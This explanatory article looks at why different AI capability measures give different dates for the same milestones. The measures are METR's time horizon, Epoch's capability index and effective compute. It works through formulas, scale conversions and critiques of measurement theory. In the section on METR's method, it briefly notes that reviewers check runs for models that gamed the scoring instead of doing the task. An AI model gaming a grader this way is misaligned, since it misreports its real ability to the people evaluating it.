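# Why Different Measures of AI Capability Give Different Dates for the Same Milestone

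## Three scales for dating an AI milestone

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing a month of a programmer's work unaided or taking over the research that produces better AI. Some forecasters report their judgement. Others start from a capability metric, a numerical scale for comparing AI models from different dates. They decide what value on the scale counts as the milestone, look at how fast the best models are improving, and project when a model will reach that value. Three such scales are in common use. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete. A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into one number. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

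The choice of scale can move a date by well over a year. One possible milestone is an AI that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human expert a working month, about 167 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It puts the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach the one-month milestone in the spring of 2029.

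A composite index, projected from the same model, dates the same milestone some twenty months earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scored GPT-5 at 2.65, found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and fitted a formula under which a working month corresponds to a score of roughly 3.74. At that rate, the index reaches 3.74 in the summer of 2027. Effective compute gives no date until somebody decides how much compute a month-long task requires.

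### The time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A model that gets 60% on a coding test is better than one that gets 50%, but an employer can't tell from either score what work to give the model. METR addressed this by measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

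To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally under the same instructions that the AI gets. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms so that one very slow attempt has less effect on the result. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or times from quality checks. The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

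METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, specifies that the curve runs on the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The number β determines how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length, and therefore the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons that forecasters quote. Success reaches 80% on tasks 1.39/β doublings shorter than h. If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. A model with an even chance of completing ten-hour tasks would then be 80% reliable only at two-hour tasks.

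People often misread the time horizon. It measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI runs, and an AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

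The scale leaves out most work. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all are self-contained and can be scored by a program. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a new hire or a contractor, not the engineer who wrote the code. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the output as a whole instead of running automatic tests, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. One order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, or almost two years at seven months per doubling.

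The scale is also less reliable for very long tasks, which are scarce and expensive to time. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, it addressed the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used far longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates.

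### The composite index

A benchmark that every model fails one year may no longer distinguish between good models the next, because they all score near full marks. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark also can't be compared directly. A composite index addresses both problems by using a large table of results to estimate one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who took different exams.

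The index that forecasters use most is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The equation at its core, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is short:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and the model's ECI is the estimate of C. D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is the same logistic function as before. If C equals D, the model should score 50%.

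The slope measures how quickly a benchmark's scores rise with ECI. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ECI on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

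A statistical fit estimates every C, D and α at once. Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model as well as a best estimate. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach behind the ECI, used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Neither fit uses release dates or training compute. This matters for forecasting because Ho and colleagues found that capability rose in roughly a straight line over time, and they had not built that trend into the fit.

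The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The equation predicts the same scores if ten is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. To fix them, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues instead gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch's scale and about 0.84 apart on theirs. Switching between the scales cannot change a forecast date, because it multiplies the distance to the milestone and the yearly gain by the same factor.

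The main difficulty is that a score has no meaning on its own. Nothing in the fit marks the point on the index where an AI can replace a programmer. Ho and colleagues concede that GPT-5's score has no meaning by itself, and suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" instead, each about one point on their scale. That helps people who remember using both models, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many jumps away a milestone is.

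The index covers only benchmarks that already exist. Epoch AI aims for tests that are diverse and economically valuable, but it can only include those with a score between 0 and 1, and it acknowledges that developers can tune their models to popular tests. A highly specialised model may excel in its own field and still get a low ECI. A single number also hides differences between companies' models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Nor does a high score guarantee competent office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

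### Effective compute

Models trained with more compute, measured in arithmetic operations, have generally been better. But training compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

Suppose a company trains a model in the reference year with 10²⁶ operations. Two years later it trains another with 8 × 10²⁶, using methods that need only a quarter as much computation for the same result. The later model's effective compute is 8 × 4 = 32 times the earlier model's, so matching it with the reference year's methods would take 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Forecasters work with the logarithm of effective compute, so the two factors add. Hardware and spending contribute 0.9 orders of magnitude and better algorithms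 contribute 0.6, for a total of 1.5.

Training compute is an attractive scale because its growth has visible causes. Companies announce data centres years ahead, and a forecaster can consider what would happen if investment slowed. But compute only measures what went into a model, so forecasters need other evidence to link it to an ability. The scale also omits computation after training, though a finished model can often do better on a hard problem if it is allowed to work for longer.

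Researchers also can't observe the efficiency gain directly, so they infer it from how well models perform for the compute they used. Ho and colleagues made one such estimate from their own index. Researchers have to estimate the threshold from other measures too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their model at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used time horizons to set the effective compute required for their coding milestone. They have since added two other ways to set it, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and were surprised to get quite similar dates from all three. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the threshold, but it doesn't test the growth of compute, because all three methods take that growth from the same model.

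### From a scale to a date

Once a forecaster has a scale, the simplest projection needs three numbers:

crossing date = today + (threshold − current value) / yearly rate

The threshold is the value the forecaster treats as equivalent to the milestone, and the crossing date is when the projection reaches it. The formula uses an index score directly but takes the logarithm of time horizon and compute, because both have grown exponentially. For time horizon, this amounts to multiplying the number of doublings that remain by the doubling time.

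On METR's measure, going from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is a 73-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings, which take 43 months at seven months each. On the index, the same milestone takes (3.74 − 2.65) / 0.55, or just under two years. Most of the disagreement comes from the difference in rates. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.55 points a year corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon every 4.1 months. If METR's measure had doubled that fast, its date would be about eighteen months earlier. The remaining month or two comes from the starting value, because the conversion gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, somewhat longer than METR measured.

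More recent figures fit the faster rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the horizon of the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has reached about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month after two more doublings, around the middle of 2027.

The date depends on all three numbers in the formula and on the assumption that progress follows a straight line.

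The threshold is usually the least firmly grounded number. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for full coding automation from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. On a straight extrapolation, that change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by nearly nine months at his old doubling time of 5.5 months, without any new measurement. He also shortened the doubling time to 4 months in the same update, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

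The starting value looks like a plain fact and often isn't. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. From one end of that interval to the other is 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at four months each. There is uncertainty in the human timings too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he or she tried. (One bias remained untestable: METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.)

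The starting value depends even more on whose work the forecaster has in mind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons inferred from the ECI with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a forecaster who dates a milestone in real research work from the benchmark figure starts that many doublings too far along.

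The rate depends on which years and which abilities go into the trend. METR's figure of seven months covers the whole period since 2019. METR (2026) got the same figure, 196 days, after measuring the newer models again on a larger set of tasks, but a line through only the recent models is steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers.

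The date also depends on the shape of the curve. The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. METR found that this exponential pattern fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Some forecasters still expect doublings to get shorter, because an AI that can manage a one-year project may need little extra skill to manage a two-year one. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months, instead of the 40 they would take at a constant four months each, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness of the time horizon for their purposes, because people strongly disagree about the curve's shape and the dates vary enormously with it.

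Past data cannot easily settle the question, because a bend in the trend may come from the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

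### The milestones

Three milestones recur in forecasts of this kind, and they differ in how closely anyone can tie them to a scale.

A one-month time horizon on METR's scale means a 50% chance of success at tasks that take a human expert a month. That could be a working month of about 167 hours or a calendar month of more than 700, a difference of about two doublings. Weeks are ambiguous in the same way. Ho and colleagues, for instance, projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028. Their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for that date, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks. Since 11 is closer to 17, they appear to have meant calendar weeks of 168 hours. Reading the forecast in working weeks would make the projected horizon seem several times shorter than it was.

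Automated Coder is the AI Futures Project's name for an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is based on a company's choice rather than a test score, so any time horizon attached to it is a judgement. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to it. In August 2026, their median dates for Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

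The last milestone, 99% automation of AI research and development, is the point at which AI systems do 99% of the work of making better AI. That work includes programming, choosing which experiments to run, judging whether results are believable and dropping projects that aren't working. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a similar milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 they all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

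The time horizon is the poorest guide to research of this kind. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. The same models had measured time horizons of days on tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster who uses the time horizon to date 99% automation has to guess how many more doublings would close that gap, or whether longer coding tasks would close it at all.

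## Why changing the scale can change the date

Changing the scale can change the date because each forecaster usually draws a straight line on a preferred scale, and a line that is straight on one scale can be bent on another. Converting a finished forecast to another scale doesn't change its date. A weather service that expects the temperature to fall below 0°C on Thursday also expects it to fall below 32°F on Thursday. AI forecasts would also give the same date on different scales if forecasters shared one projected path and converted the threshold with one formula.

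### When two scales must agree

Let C(t) be the best model's projected score at date t on one capability metric, and let c* be the threshold. Suppose a second metric always equals g(C), where g is an increasing function: whenever the first score goes up, so does the second. The converted threshold is g(c*). Because g is increasing,

C(t) ≥ c* exactly when g(C(t)) ≥ g(c*)

Both conditions become true on the same day, so the crossing date is the same on both metrics, however curved g is.

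For example, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts an index score C into a time horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. Their projected index reaches the score for a horizon of one working month just under two years after GPT-5. Converting the projected scores into horizons gives the same date, even though the score rises in a straight line and the horizon rises exponentially.

Now let two forecasters extrapolate separately. The first assumes that C gains a constant amount r each year. On the second metric, this path rises at a yearly rate of

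g′(C) × r

where g′(C) is the slope of g at the current score. The rate is constant only if g has the same slope everywhere, which means that g(C) = aC + b for some fixed a and b. In that case, a straight line on either metric gives the same date. If g gets steeper as C rises, steady gains on the first metric become growing gains on the second, and a forecaster who extends the second metric at its present pace gets a later date. If g flattens out, that forecaster gets an earlier one.

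So two people who have the same measurements, the same threshold and an exact conversion g between two metrics can disagree about the date only if they assume progress is linear on different metrics. If g is curved, progress can be linear on at most one of the two metrics, and may be linear on neither.

The two straight lines must also cover the same period. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the horizon is a linear function of the index, so a curved conversion can't explain why the two metrics give dates twenty months apart for a one-month horizon. Most of that gap comes from using different years to estimate each rate. METR's trend starts in 2019, while Ho and colleagues' main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards. If progress has sped up, the slope depends on the starting year, whatever the scale.

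One reason to expect the conversion to bend eventually is that an AI that could do tasks of any length, including tasks no human can do, would have an infinite time horizon but a finite index score. The horizon would have to start growing faster relative to the index somewhere before that point. A participant in a discussion on the writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter accepted this argument but pointed out that it doesn't show when the faster growth would start, and that this growth may come more from how people measure AI than from any jump in skill.

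### How much a bend matters

Take again a first doubling of 4 months. One forecaster expects every later doubling to take as long, and another expects each to take 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

constant doublings: 4n months

shrinking doublings: 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Doublings to the milestone | Constant | Shrinking | Gap |
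|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 15 months | 13 months | 2 months |
| 7.6 | 30 months | 22 months | 8 months |
| 15 | 60 months | 32 months | 28 months |

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. Getting from there to a working month takes 3.8 doublings, and the shape of the curve hardly affects the date. Fifteen doublings lead to nearly 200 years of full-time work, and the two forecasts for that milestone are more than two years apart. The gap between the forecasts grows faster than the number of doublings, and is about four times as wide at 7.6 doublings as at 3.8.

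The forecast that each doubling will take less time than the last is also a straight line on a different scale. If n is the number of doublings, the score x = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) rises by exactly one unit every 4 months under this forecast. The threshold of 3.8 doublings becomes 3.3 units, and the threshold of 15 doublings becomes 7.9 units, which take 13 and 32 months as before. Neither forecaster has made a conversion error, but they expect progress to be linear on different scales.

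New measurements won't settle the matter quickly. After 13 months, the accelerating path has completed 3.8 doublings and the steady one 3.3, so one horizon is about 40% longer than the other. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of more than 12. The two curves are therefore hard to tell apart over the stretch where forecasters will soon have data, and they diverge most where there isn't any. (The AI Futures Project gives its forecasting model a parameter for this curvature.)

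### When the conversion is only approximate

No real conversion between these metrics is exact. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to about 60% of the models for which METR had measured a horizon, kept the rest to check it, and reported an R² of 0.85, meaning that the index accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Models with the same index score can have different horizons, so a threshold converted from one metric to the other is a range. At a growth rate of 0.55 points a year, an error of 0.1 points in the threshold moves the date by about two months.

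The date can also depend on the direction of the fit, because a least-squares line that predicts the horizon from the index differs from one that predicts the index from the horizon. If 0.85 is the squared correlation, the second line puts the index score for a distant horizon threshold about 15% closer to the sample average. Scatter alone can therefore produce two different dates, even when the underlying relation is linear.

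A harder problem is that AI has more than one skill. Suppose an index averages coding and everything else, while the time horizon depends on coding alone. If both skills have been rising by one unit a year, data on past models would suggest an exact conversion between the index and the time horizon. AI companies then shift their effort towards coding, which starts gaining 1.5 units a year while everything else gains 0.5. The index still rises by one unit a year, but a milestone that needs three more units of coding skill arrives in two years, not the three that the index and the old conversion imply.

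Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.68 for pairs from the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.79 for pairs from different fields. These results are good evidence for a strong common factor. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second factor, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham called "Claudiness" after the models that show it. High correlations between benchmarks are partly due to newer models being better at nearly everything, and they don't guarantee that the mix of skills will stay the same up to the milestone.

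The conversion between two scales can also change over time. Epoch AI reports that, when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues' formula implies about 4.5 points per doubling once their scores are put on Epoch's scale. The two figures agree well, but they describe much the same generation of models, so their agreement doesn't show that the conversion holds for other generations. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

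The time horizon has a similar weakness at its long end. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of METR's range, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason in principle why this pattern should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levelled off again beyond 30 hours, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen the horizon. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving.

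### The argument that no scale is evenly spaced

The derivation above assumes that it makes sense to ask which scale progress is linear on. Lewis (2026) disputes a closely related assumption in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which argues that no existing metric can measure how large an advance in AI capability was.

The argument depends on the idea of an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale. A rise from 10° to 20° is the same size as a rise from 20° to 30°, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines each type of scale by the transformations that preserve its meaning. An ordinal scale, which only ranks things, keeps its meaning under any increasing function. An interval scale keeps its meaning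 only under ax + b, with a greater than zero. These are also the only conversions under which straight-line forecasts always give the same date, so if a metric is merely ordinal, its units give a forecaster no reason to fit a straight line to it rather than to a nonlinear transformation of it.

The same work lists a capability score from item response theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. The ECI is modelled on item response theory, which is a branch of educational testing. Lewis argues that the theory's scores should not be called an interval scale.

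#### Where the index gets its intervals

A link function is the curve that converts the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty into an expected score. The ECI uses the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, a model at that difficulty 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. Going from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the shape of the curve and can't be determined from the benchmark results alone.

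Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. It fitted their data about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. But the two shapes can give different sizes for the same advance. Improving from 88% to 95% on a benchmark is almost as big a step as improving from 27% to 50% with the logistic curve, but less than a third as big with the clipped line.

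The problem is general. Suppose a model gives the expected score as F(C − D), where C is capability, D is difficulty, and F is the link function. We can replace every C with g(C) and every D with g(D), where g is any increasing function, and have the formula undo g before taking the difference. The new model predicts exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result can favor one model over the other, but the distances between AIs can change. We choose between them by the convention that the formula should use a simple difference and a standard curve.

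Tests of people have the same problem. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes an examinee who stands at 0.600 measured by items, 0.391 on the trait scale and 0.227 in the cohort. Lewis points to attempts to join tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, children seem to learn either faster or more slowly as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

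Lewis concedes that choosing another common link function would probably change the ECI only in detail. Across models, the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking, so the broad picture stays similar even when the scale is heavily distorted. But this is a weak defence of the ECI's units, because ranking is a poor measure of progress. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would rise much further without any extra advance in AI.

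The more serious worry is that the ECI uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, only shifting and stretching it. Lewis doubts that scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all respond to general capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the results would determine only the order of the models. If all benchmarks instead had the same shape and slope, one unit of capability would add the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure.) The ECI would then be a real interval scale, but its benchmarks have different slopes, with ARC-AGI's more than twice WeirdML's.

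#### Why human time may exaggerate

The time horizon looks safer, because minutes have a true zero and a fixed length. Lewis's objection is that minutes may be a poor unit of difficulty. Psychometricians find that the times people take on test questions are roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. A common model of this is:

log(time) = difficulty of the task − ability of the person + noise

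Under this model, a less able person takes longer than a more able one by the same factor on every task, and each equal step in difficulty multiplies everyone's time by the same factor. If an AI's ability rose at a constant rate, its time horizon would therefore grow exponentially. The exponential would come from how people's completion times increase with task difficulty rather than from the AI.

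METR's data fit this account fairly well. When people repeat a task, their completion times vary roughly in proportion to the task's length. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's codebase, though much of that advantage may have come from knowing the code. Lewis also finds that each 6-percentage-point gain in score on METR's tasks goes with about one doubling of the horizon. Fithian's reanalysis also supports this account. It estimated each AI's ability from its successes and failures, using a model with one slope for all AIs. After rescaling, those abilities matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996).

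However, the evidence from human timings is weaker than it looks, because the psychometric model assumes the logarithm, much as the ECI assumes the logistic curve. The model's good fit shows that differences between people are multiplicative, but not that every tenfold increase in task time adds the same amount of difficulty.

In Lewis's most striking example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to raw minutes, the step between those two versions would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That is absurd, which is strong evidence against treating the horizon as an amount of capability. The usual forecasting method avoids this problem because it takes the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, which is large but plausible.

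Effective compute has this problem too. It is a ratio scale of computation, so "ten times as much" has a definite meaning, but Lewis notes that ten times the effective compute needn't make a model ten times as capable.

#### Better units don't close the gap

Some researchers have tried to give test scores a better-defined unit. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg, 2024) shows how to convert the ability scale of any fitted item response model into a ratio scale measured in bits, which makes these models easier to compare.

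*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) defines difficulty before anyone takes the test. The test asks an AI to continue a sequence whose underlying rule it has to discover. An item's difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest description of a rule that produces the answer, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run the rule. Each extra bit roughly doubles the search needed to find the rule. A small language model determines the description lengths, so the test's designer can make items too hard for any current AI and still know how hard they are. In a first trial with twelve AIs, performance fell as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the AIs' abilities correlated with the ECI at 0.76.

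This removes the dependence on which models and benchmarks are in the sample, but not on the choice of language model. It also doesn't solve what Lewis regards as the deeper problem, which is that even a perfect scale for skill at benchmark questions wouldn't show how that skill relates to the ability someone cares about. For example, forty more bits of pattern-finding might make an AI slightly or vastly better at programming.

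*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, had raised a similar doubt about using time to measure difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but nobody would call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard computationally, scientifically or socially, and counting hours doesn't put these kinds of difficulty on one scale.

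### How well the argument holds up

The commenters who replied to Lewis mostly accept the premise. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another was fairly certain that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. That commenter used the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which a player's odds of beating an opponent equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo ratings, used in chess, are a logarithm of those strengths, scaled so that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A rating that rises linearly therefore describes the same progress as a strength that rises exponentially. Lewis makes much the same point about the two AI charts. If that is right, people who argue over whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential are often arguing about units. The derivation on increasing functions shows that a change of units alone can't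 move a date.

A third commenter objected that even temperature is less simple than Lewis makes it. Two kinds of thermometer, each apparently linear, may agree only at the two points used to calibrate them. Kelvins may not be the right unit for every purpose, since chemists and cosmologists care about very different changes. Engineers cope by building models that predict some tangible result from what they can measure, and by constantly checking those models. Lewis's essay had partly anticipated this objection. Physicists did arrive at a sound temperature scale, but it took them a long time, and they had fixed points such as freezing and boiling, while AI has few comparable anchors.

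Lewis suggests that economic measures are the least bad because a dollar has a clear meaning. One commenter replied that revenue is a nice number, but that its trend implies Anthropic's revenue will equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. Dollars have a true zero and equal intervals, yet extending the trend still produces a forecast that hardly anyone would believe. A good unit therefore doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue, and it seems to follow that a trend measured in a poor unit can still be useful.

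Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This claim about the size of advances is open to challenge. When Ho and colleagues extended their index back to older models, GPT-4 scored 0.6 points above GPT-3 and GPT-5 scored 1.0 points above GPT-4, although many people had found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the progress less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals never had to match anyone's impressions. Epoch itself warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

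A forecaster can use a weaker claim, that the index has risen steadily and will keep doing so for a while. There is some evidence for the first part. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores have advanced linearly since September 2024, and the scale is fitted without release dates, so it wasn't adjusted to produce a straight line. The time horizon's exponential trend wasn't built into its scale either. In reply to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, defenders of METR compared that trend to scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve with more compute. They argued that scaling laws weren't derived from first principles either, yet have been useful. The essay's defense was that the evidence for scaling laws is stronger, and that even scaling laws reveal little about when AI will transform the world.

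Lewis expects less trouble than the essay's tone suggests. When a reader proposed refitting the ECI with other link functions, or using only benchmarks older than the model being scored, Lewis guessed that the upward trend and its recent speed-up would largely survive. Failing such tests would be strong evidence that the scale isn't evenly spaced, though passing them wouldn't prove that it is. That seems a fair standard, and it makes the index a reasonable basis for short projections. Long projections are less secure, because we can't tell from a steady past trend whether the index, the logarithm of the horizon or some third scale will continue in a straight line.

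### Which claims survive

Claims about size are affected most, because without an interval scale nobody can establish that one release was twice the advance of another, or that AI is halfway to replacing programmers. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* made this case earlier against benchmarks that are loose collections of tasks, which stretch some parts of progress and compress others. Vaintrob was less concerned about time horizons, because they estimate a real quantity.

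Gradual acceleration is vulnerable as well, since a suitable change of scale can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line or a slowdown. A sudden change of pace is more robust. If yearly gains on one metric jump from r₁ to r₂, gains on the other jump from g′(C) × r₁ to g′(C) × r₂. The ratio is the same on both, provided that g is smooth at that point. (Lewis suspects that it wasn't smooth in 2024, when both metrics seemed to speed up.)

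Converting scores from one metric to another preserves their order if higher scores always convert to higher scores. A model that outscores another on the first metric also outscores it on the second, and a projected path that passes one threshold before another passes them in the same order on both metrics. Close rankings can still be wrong because real scores are noisy and skills differ, but this is ordinary measurement error.

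A milestone's date also stays the same when the scale changes, if the milestone is an event that people could observe. Lewis notes that a reader can't easily tell whether to care about an ECI of 300, whereas unemployment doubling needs no explanation. For example, the day on which an AI company first becomes more willing to lose its human programmers than its coding AI doesn't depend on the units of any scale. Lewis accepts that forecasters may extend a trend to a threshold. The forecast then depends on the claim that reaching a given number of ECI points, hours or operations will bring about the event, and that claim needs evidence from outside the scale.

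## Models measured on two scales at once

Researchers can test a conversion between two capability metrics only on models measured on both. By spring 2026, about twenty models had both an index score and a time horizon. Compute is harder to connect to either measure, and the evidence comes mostly from a few families of openly released models.

### From index to time horizon

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to about 60% of the models with measured horizons converts an index score into minutes:

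time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19.

GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives exp(5.20), or 181 minutes, against the 137 that METR originally measured.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists results for 19 models on METR's later, larger set of tasks, where GPT-5 has a horizon of 203 minutes. That is more than half a doubling above its earlier measurement, although the model had not changed. The formula's prediction falls between the two measurements.

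The table compares the formula with the newer measurements for eight models. This comparison isn't a clean test, because some of these models were probably in the 60% used for the fit, and the two teams may have run the same model with different settings.

| Model | Index score | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
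| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
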